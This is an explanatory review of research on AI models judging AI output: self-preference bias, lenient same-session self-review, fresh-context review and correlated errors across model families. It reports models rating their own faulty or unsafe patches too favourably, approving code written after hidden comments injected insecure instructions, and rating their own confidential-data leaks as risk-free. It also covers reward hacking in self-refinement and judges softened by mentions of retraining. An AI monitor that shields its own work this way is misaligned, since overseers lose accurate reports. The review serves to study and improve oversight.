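Qwen2.5-0.5B chooses roughly at random, whoever wrote the answer. Across all the experiments, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported. In 44% of the experiments no positive bias was left, and half of them lost statistical significance. The remaining bias was mostly in larger models, and the Qwen2.5 family showed it fairly consistently. The control removed the smallest share of the bias on questions that test truthfulness, but a strong signal also remained on MMLU, where answers can be checked. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point difference in mathematics comes from only 20 questions, but it also showed differences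 of 19 points on MMLU and 10 points on code.

The control depends on the other model's losing answer being about as obviously wrong as the judge's own. A more obvious error would make the judge look biased towards itself, and a subtler one would hide a bias. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer, and then only substitutes from models of similar ability. Both analyses gave consistent results, though with more statistical noise.

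I think this is the best evidence so far on how much of the effect is real self-preference, and it suggests that earlier studies greatly overstated it. But weaker self-preference doesn't make a model a good check on itself. The judge had already given the worse answer to each test question, and it often preferred losing answers to those questions regardless of who wrote them. A different judge that understood the questions would catch more of the mistakes. The case for independence rests mainly on errors that a judge shares with the model it judges, and these remain even when there is no self-preference.

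### How large the bias is and which way it goes

Some models underrate their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The researchers took the rate at which a judge chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when neither was its own.

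The scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to zero. A score near zero doesn't always indicate a fair judge, since Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001 because it almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two was swapped.

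These scores also reflect factors other than self-preference. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it would treat an equally long answer from another model the same way. The two scoring models also differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling a pair equal, so some "equal" pairs probably had a better answer. The spread of scores from strongly positive to strongly negative is more convincing than any one model's exact score.

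An earlier study, *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar spread. It had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 prompts and turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. It then compared the rating each model gave itself with the average rating the others gave it. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 prompts, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. The percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. The other judges can also be wrong, so a model that rates itself lower than they do may just be a stricter and more accurate judge.

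The bias looks more uniform when models judge image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 models rated their own captions higher than the other judges did on average. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It gave this caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their average.

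GPT-4o was among the judges that overrated their own captions, though only mildly, but it underrated its own answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Although the two studies measure bias differently, their conflicting results are a reason not to treat self-preference as a fixed trait of a model, so a developer would have to measure it for each task.

There is less evidence for the newest models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that overrated its own work on such tasks would approve work that isn't good enough. To test for this, each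 model could compare better human work with its own output and then with another model's. If it preferred its own output to the human work but did not prefer the other model's, that would point to self-preference rather than a general preference for AI-written text or a failure to see what makes the human work better.

### What might cause it

One proposed explanation is that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. To test whether this ability drives self-preference, they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summary from a pair about the same article. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The researchers then asked the models which summary was better, a question the training hadn't covered. The better a model recognised its own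 summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

They also checked other explanations. Training might have improved the models' summaries, which would make a stronger preference for them reasonable, but judges didn't generally prefer the trained models' summaries. Training on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, gave results that followed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers still say that the correlation doesn't prove causation, and they left at least one alternative open. The recognition and preference questions both ask the model to choose one of two summaries, so a model trained to choose its own in answer to the first may keep doing so in answer to the second, even if recognition doesn't affect how it judges quality.

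In a second test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name. The other dataset showed no clear reversal, and neither did Llama 2. This shows that a label can sway some judges, but not that they recognize their own work without one. A control by Roytburg and colleagues also counts against the recognition theory. When they reran the summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supported other models' losing summaries more than their own, so there was no positive bias for recognition to explain. The rerun covers only comparisons in which GPT-5 judged the model's own summary to be worse, and there were between 59 and 173 of these for each model and dataset.

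Familiarity could also lead a model to overrate its own outputs, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own output tends to have low perplexity. If a judge scores text more highly because it is unsurprising, it will overrate its own work. According to Koyama and colleagues, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that judges do overrate low-perplexity text. This would also explain why a judge might favour text from similar models. But clear, conventional writing is often both good and unsurprising, so a correlation between perplexity and scores is weak evidence by itself. A stronger test would vary a text's perplexity while keeping its quality the same.

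Work by Zhang and colleagues indirectly supports the familiarity explanation. They trained a small neural network to correct judges' verdicts, partly from how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt. The corrected ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.65 for the uncorrected ratings. When they removed the resemblance information, the correlation fell to 0.51. Resemblance to the judge's own answer seems to help predict the judge's errors. However, removing this information also cut the network's input to a third of its size, which could have caused part of the drop.

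*Beyond the Surface* tests a third explanation, writing style. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same style, either attractive or humorous, while trying to preserve their content. In the attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. In the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. These results suggest that surface features account for a good part of the measured bias, and they are better causal evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text itself. But rewriting a text also makes it harder to recognise and less familiar to the model that wrote it, so all three explanations predict a fall, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

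The same study looked at *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The models' DBG scores were then 2.1 and 1.1 points, lower than in either set of earlier scores the paper reports (10.5 and 2.1 in one, 6.1 and 7.6 in the other). So differences in training data probably contribute to the bias, but they can't be the whole cause, because models that hadn't yet been post-trained also favoured themselves.

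Shared training data would be the wrong remedy, though. Two models trained on the same conversations will tend to write similar answers, which makes each less likely to favor its own, but they may also learn the same mistakes. The DBG score could then improve while the models became worse at checking each other.

### What reduces it and what remains

Hiding the author's name doesn't eliminate the bias, since the pairwise experiments above hid it and still found bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research found that large models favoured themselves less when they saw the real names, while smaller models favoured themselves more. Removing names also doesn't prevent self-attribution bias, which occurs when the conversation presents an output as the judge's own earlier turn.

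Paraphrasing the answers or replacing words with synonyms hides authorship more thoroughly. Roytburg and colleagues reran a study of this method on reading comprehension questions. With their control in place, only one of the three judges, Llama 4 Scout, favoured its own answers, by 6.5 points. The other two showed no self-preference, so paraphrasing had none to remove.

Rewriting the style more heavily reduces the bias, but Llama-3.1-8B kept more than a third of its DBG score and Qwen2.5-7B kept 70%. Rewriting an email also carries little risk, but rewriting is unsuitable for work such as code patches and proofs because it may introduce or fix a mistake. The judge would then be checking something other than what the generator produced.

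Calibration adjusts the judges' ratings without changing the text they rate. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. On the 100 new prompts, the gap between a model's rating of itself and the others' ratings of it ranged from −21% to +56% before correction and from −15% to +4% after. But the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings correlated at 0.89 with human ratings, compared with 0.81 for the corrected judges individually. If a developer already has ratings from all ten models, averaging them is simpler and works better.

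Calibration can also make judges agree on the wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about each judge's own answers, the judges' ratings moved even closer together than with the full method but matched human ratings less well than before any correction. The researchers call this a "false consensus".

Averaging several judges can likewise preserve any error that most of them share. Koyama and colleagues combined five of their caption judges, and the average showed much less preference for any one model's captions. It agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did on one benchmark and slightly worse on another. But they measure bias as departure from the other judges' scores, and an average departs less from the group almost by definition.

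An easier approach is to change what the judge is asked. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of the five was the verdict. This is meant to stop one appealing feature, such as a familiar layout, from deciding the result. In four judges with a strong bias, it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the bias of the other three fell by less than 20% on average. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers, so the method is worth trying, but around two-thirds of the bias remained.

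Evidence is mixed on whether asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained to produce long reasoning backed them least often. With the control for difficult questions, Roytburg and colleagues found that the effect was inconsistent and that reasoning tended to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Reasoning may help a judge work out the right answer, and so catch some mistakes regardless of which model made them, but do little about any preference for its own work, which could explain the mixed results. If so, it is still worth using on problems the judge can solve with more thought, but it won't help when the judge's reasoning repeats the generator's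 mistake.

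## Separate prompts and fresh conversations

A developer can keep the same model as judge and change only the conversation in which it judges. The easiest way to get a review of the Django patch is to ask the agent, in the session where it wrote the patch, whether the patch is correct. This takes one extra message, and it adds little computation because the provider can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. The alternative is *fresh-context review*, in which the developer gives the patch to the same model in a new conversation.

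A new conversation can't give a model knowledge it lacks, such as how Python compares 1 with True. But the weights are identical, so any consistent difference between the model's verdicts in the original and new conversations must come from the conversation.

### One patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues ran the most direct test of this, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote patches for real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench and rated each patch's correctness out of 10, either in the same response, in the next turn or in a new conversation. The researchers chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. The official tests determined whether each patch worked.

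AUROC measures how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs of patches in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
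| In the next turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same response | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the two groups overlapped more, and a developer couldn't fix this by raising the pass mark. A pass mark two points higher would have cancelled the bias if the model had added two points to every patch it saw as its own.

Another experiment tested whether a model would approve insecure code. The researchers hid comments in the code, written to look like a maintainer's notes, that asked for unsafe methods such as database queries an attacker could hijack. They kept only the cases in which the model had followed these instructions, and asked it whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve when the conversation presented the patch as its own work. Every patch was unsafe, so the extra approvals were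 all false acceptances.

The largest changes came in a simulation where an agent handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own action. Reversals like this were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

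### What triggers the leniency

Self-attribution bias doesn't come from knowing who the author is. In new conversations, Khullar and colleagues told the judge that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. A model's average ratings under these prompts were usually within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Labels had more effect in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, but that experiment had older models choose between two summaries.

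The position of the patch in the conversation matters much more, though mainly when the judge really did write it. When the researchers inserted another model's patch into the judge's previous turn, most of the inflation disappeared. In *Self-attribution bias: when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a LessWrong post about the study, they also report that models in new conversations were hardly more lenient with their own patches than with those of other models. For code, then, the bias seems to require both that the judge wrote the patch and that the patch appears in its previous turn. Nobody has yet shown why. Khullar and colleagues compare it to commitment bias in people, who tend to defend a course of action because they chose it, but leave the mechanism in the model to future work.

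*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related failure, the self-correction blind spot, in which a model corrects an error in its own output less often than the same error in text from outside. The reduction was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models corrected themselves more often when a word such as "But" or "However" was inserted after the error, so they evidently had the knowledge they needed. The paper proposes that the blind spot arises because the models' training data contained few examples of writers catching their own mistakes. Stopping to correct oneself is a different task from giving a verdict on request, but in both cases the model can recognise an error and fails to do so when the error is in its own turn.

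Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why an ordinary test can miss it

To measure a reviewer's reliability, developers usually label a set of patches and run the reviewer on them. This test can miss self-attribution bias completely, because the reviewer didn't write the patches. In the study, judges that rated another model's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 even in the two formats that presented the patches as the judge's own. A developer who saw that figure would conclude that same-session review is safe and deploy it on the model's own patches, where the AUROC is 0.89 or 0.92.

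The study's text and one of its chart captions are inconsistent about which model did the rating here, so the judge may have changed along with the author of the patches. In a more convincing separate experiment, models rated their own and each other's patches, and the inflation was concentrated in cases where the judge and author were the same model. Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias, since models underrated the risk of some prepared computer-use scenarios when these appeared as their own actions. But a reassuring result on fixed examples is weak evidence, and a developer should also test the judge on work it has just produced.

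The direction of the effect is well established, because the patch and the model stayed the same while the conversation changed, but its size is less certain. An AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation is far better than judges achieve in most studies of code review. GPT-4.1, for example, missed most of the defective Django attempts when it saw only the patches. The patches in this experiment must have been unusually easy to tell apart, and the effect of same-session review may be larger or smaller on harder ones. Khullar and colleagues also used short, simple interactions, so the effect in an hours-long coding session is unknown.

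### A weaker result with planted errors

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found that a new conversation helped much less. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions.

Song scored the reviews by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of reported errors that match a planted one, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.

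| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The artifact and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

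The first version of the paper reported that fresh-context review was significantly better than a single same-session review. Song later re-examined the records and found that, for one of the three runs of same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. He couldn't confirm that these descriptions were the model's own output, so he excluded the run. Without it, the difference is 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The difference between fresh-context review and a second same-session review is still significant (p = 0.004).

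Song takes the surviving result as evidence that a second look works better in a new session. However, the second same-session review may have scored low more because it was a repeat than because it took place in the same conversation. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song gave the same artifacts a second review in another new session, with no information from the first, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.263. (Both figures are higher than in the earlier study because a different program matched the reports to the planted errors.) Together, the two reviews found 3.1 of the five errors in an average artifact, compared with 2.6 for one review, but the number of false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7. Some of these may be real flaws that nobody planted. Even so, repeating a review seems to produce a lot of noise, whether in the same session or a new one.

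The studies by Khullar and by Song can both be right. They differ most in where the errors came from. Khullar's models judged mistakes they had made themselves, while Song's reviewer looked for mistakes that someone had inserted into its work. An inserted error is closer to another model's patch, for which Khullar and colleagues found little bias.

They also measured different things. A self-attributing judge rates a bad patch too highly, but Song counted how many errors the reviewer listed. A reviewer could list a flaw and still be too generous about how much it matters, which F1 wouldn't measure. Song's fresh reviewer also lacked the original request, whereas Khullar's judges could read the software issue in every condition.

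Finally, Song's data are noisy. The F1 of fresh-context review was 37.2% in the first run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, so it varied far more between runs than between the two conditions being compared. The reviewer also wrote in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one, and the program that matched reports to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords. These results could hide a moderate benefit or a small harm. Khullar's experiment is better evidence on whether a conversation biases a verdict, but Song's still shows that opening a new session doesn't by itself make a model good at finding errors.

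### How well agents check their own work

Coding agents usually check their work unprompted before they stop. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable these checks are. They ran ten agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several Qwen models, three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, where an agent works by typing commands. For each attempt, they identified the agent's first complete solution, recreated it in a clean environment, and ran the official test on it. They then compared the test's result with that of the agent's own check.

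The agents checked their solutions more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when a check reported no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

The last figure depends on how often the agents' first solutions were right. On average, 32 of every 100 were correct. In their checks, the agents passed about 29 of these and about 26 of the 68 wrong ones. A pass therefore raised the chance that a solution was right from 32% to just over half, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable.

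Stronger agents tended to catch a smaller share of their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 50%, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, caught 70%. GPT-5.5's passes were still more trustworthy because its first solutions were right about four times as often. Of the solutions it passed, 64% were correct, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5's lower detection rate may have the same cause as Li's results, if stronger agents fail in less obvious ways.

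For these checks, the agents ran programs, inspected files and wrote tests rather than only giving opinions. In one example, an agent gave a completed mathematical proof to a proof checker, which rejected it and identified the faulty line, and the agent then fixed the proof. The checker had no access to the agent's assumptions, so its result couldn't depend on them. A test that the agent writes for itself offers less protection because it can repeat the agent's mistake.

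Luo and colleagues didn't have an independent checker examine the same solutions, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from checking in the same session. This comparison would be fairly easy to add, since their method already restores each first solution in a clean environment where another session could inspect it. They relied on three language models to identify when a solution was complete and what the agent's check had found. On 20 examples reviewed by people, these models got all of the labels right between 77% and 87% of the time, so the reported percentages are approximate.

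Part of the weakness is a lack of skill, which training can reduce. In another experiment, as soon as smaller Qwen models had a complete solution, a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over, then checked and repaired it. Training the smaller models on these continuations raised their success rate on the benchmark by 10 to 17 percentage points.

### Earlier attempts to separate writing from checking

Researchers had already seen problems with shared conversations in older models. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and gave feedback, the author revised it, and the cycle repeated five times. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. The problem was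 milder with GPT-4.

A copy of the judge that was shown one essay at a time, without the dialogue, gave scores close to the human ones. This copy also had no influence on the revisions, so the author couldn't adapt its essays to that copy's scoring. Either difference might explain the closer agreement. The researchers then varied how much of the dialogue the author and the judge were given. When both were given the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones. When one was given more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The inflation seemed to depend more on sharing the same context than on its length, though the experiment used only 23 original essays.

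Chain-of-Verification, a method for correcting factual errors, separates the two jobs more finely. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model writes a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago", and removes her from the list.

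The researchers compared versions that differed in what the model could see while it answered the check questions. In the *factored* version, it answered each question in a separate prompt that didn't contain the draft. All versions used Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. The table gives the share of listed people who belonged on the list, and a factual accuracy score for biographies.

| Version | What the model saw when it answered the check questions | Correct names in lists | Accuracy of biographies |
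|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with no checking | – | 17% | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 29% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | 36% | not tested |
| Factored | One question, without the draft | 32% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with a separate step to compare answers and draft | One question, without the draft | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, by 3 to 7 points in this table. The researchers attribute this to a model's tendency to repeat an earlier mistake that is in its context. Adding a separate step to compare the answers with the draft helped even more, raising the accuracy of the biographies by almost 8 points. The method mostly works by deleting things, including some correct answers. In the two-step version, the average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, and from 0.59 correct names to 0.38.

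In the same study, only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. It often had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it while writing a list, which is one reason a separate question can expose an error even though the weights are the same. Open questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", worked better than yes-or-no questions, such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" The yes-or-no questions repeated the draft's claim, and the model tended to agree with it whether or not it was right.

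A more recent test suggests that the benefit varies a lot between models. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a defence for conversations that contain misleading material, in which the model answers in the contaminated conversation and then checks the facts in a clean one. The best result was with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, where contaminated answers fell by 79%, from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. The median reduction across the models was 36.5%. Asking a model to reflect within the same conversation was less dependable, with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in contamination to a 14% increase.

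### Mentioning the consequences of a verdict

A new conversation can still contain things that bias a judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when their instructions mention what will happen to the model under review. Three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, classified the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In the basic instructions, the researchers told each judge only that it was a helpful assistant. In other versions, they added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

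The added text had its clearest effect on borderline responses to prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. All three judges labeled fewer of these responses unsafe under all three messages, by 2 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop was DeepSeek-R1's, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when the instructions mentioned release to millions of users. This is surprising, because that message ought to make a judge more careful. Averaged over all the safety responses, the drops were 2 to 4 points.

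The direction was less consistent on borderline responses from a second safety benchmark, where Qwen2.5-72B became very slightly stricter under two of the messages. The experiment also lacked a control message of the same length and tone that mentioned no consequences, which would show whether the stakes themselves matter. Each added message began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and mentioned an evaluation or audit, while the basic instructions did neither. Since opposite stakes had the same effect, it is plausible that the judges were reacting to something else in the added text.

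Gupta and colleagues also report finding no mention of the consequences in any of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 reasoning traces under these messages, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. They searched for keywords, including "consequence" and "production". Such common words should appear occasionally in thousands of traces about harmful requests, so a count of zero suggests the search may not have worked properly. The shift in verdicts doesn't depend on this search, and it is reason enough to leave the consequences out, since a judge doesn't need to know them to decide whether a response is safe.

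### Which parts of the prompt to separate

The case for withholding parts of the conversation from the reviewer is strongest for the turns in which the generator produced its work. But those turns can also contain the only record of what the user wanted, and a reviewer who never sees it will miss some errors.

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured this loss. Farrag had a model plant nine defects in each of 47 public software design documents, and paired each document with a conversation in which a developer and an assistant appeared to have agreed on the design. In one defect, chat commands expired after five minutes, although the developer had asked for 60 seconds. Claude Opus reviewed each document in a new session, seeing either the document alone or the document with the conversation, which the prompt presented as the reviewer's own earlier exchange.

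| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The defect is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% results from the study's design, because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reviewer could find without the conversation. The result for omitted decisions is more informative. A careful reader can sometimes notice a missing decision without the conversation, but the reviewer who had the conversation found 50% more.

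In the last row, the conversation apparently did no harm, but a separate session had scripted it, so the reviewer hadn't really taken part in it or written the document. This is consistent with Khullar and colleagues, who also found little bias in judgements of code under those conditions. Farrag's result shows that the information in a conversation is valuable, but not that a model can safely review its own work in the same conversation that produced it.

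Both findings suggest that the judge should work in a new conversation that contains the output and the requirements it has to meet, but not the generator's turns. Song's fresh reviewer did somewhat worse when it also had the original request, but this is weak evidence against including the requirements. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and many of the planted errors, such as a function that counted Saturdays as business days, were visible in the artifact itself. A request helps little in finding such errors, but a reviewer needs it to notice that something is missing.

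The judge also should not see its earlier verdicts, because scores were inflated for Pan's essays and Song's second reviews were noisy. Its fact-checking questions should go in separate prompts and should not repeat the draft's claim. Small changes in wording are a lower priority, since rephrasing the prompt barely changed how often Kohli's judges erred together.

A simple way to give the judge the requirements without the rest of the conversation is to pass on the user's messages and drop the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that the quality of responses in ordinary conversations largely held up when one-sentence summaries replaced the model's earlier replies. But users often settle a question by answering "yes" to something the model has proposed. If the developer deletes the proposal, the judge can see that the user agreed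 but not to what, so someone has to write the decision down as a requirement before the review starts.

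## Judges from a different model family

If GPT-5.4 wrote the faulty Django patch, a new session of GPT-5.4 may well miss the bug too, so the developer could ask a Gemini or Claude model to review it instead. This helps less when models from different companies make the same mistakes, which they do more often than one would expect from their separate origins.

### How similar the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which any two accurate models would share.

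On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is harmless, because two models that give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake when the leaderboard's reference answer is wrong. But faulty references don't easily explain why some pairs agree much more than others.

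Kim and colleagues used a regression to look for the causes of those differences. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more than two average models, even if they came from different developers. A developer who wants a strong judge for a strong generator therefore chooses from the models whose mistakes overlap most.

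The agreement between a few pairs of models is hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

These models are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found similar overlap among current ones. The study had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade work against written criteria, and compared their verdicts with human labels. It also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts on the same items matched its answer. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have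 been 50.3%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Each vendor's more expensive model also made these errors.

Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. On six of the seven sets of work graded on a scale, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. Failing to guess an unwritten convention is different from missing a bug. Still, Chen found that whole groups of models failed together on questions with fixed answers more often than pairwise correlations predict, even with only one model from each provider.

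### CAPA and the preference for similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how this overlap affects judging. They defined a similarity measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which compares how much two models agree with how much two independent models with the same accuracies would agree.

Suppose each model draws its answer to a multiple-choice question at random, according to the probabilities it gives the options. The chance that both draw the same option is the sum, over all options, of the first model's probability times the second's. The average of this over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, depends on the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, written p̄₁ and p̄₂:

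c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1−p̄₁)(1−p̄₂)·m

Here m is the average of 1/(n−1), where n is the number of options in a question, because independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models actually show:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 70% on questions with four options, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

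CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a correlation based only on whether each model is right or wrong. This makes it useful for studying judges, because a judge whose own answer is wrong will still tend to reject the generator's wrong answer if the two differ.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA, which measures how similar two models are. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did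 better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Accuracy alone could produce this correlation, because accurate models tend to be more similar to capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The control is imperfect because it used accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked free-text answers.

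The researchers call the effect "affinity bias", after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates who resemble them. But judges could produce it without favouring similar models as such, by accepting wrong answers that match their own mistakes. Kim and colleagues showed that this alone distorts scores. When they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, in several cases especially for models from the same developer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where the key itself was wrong.

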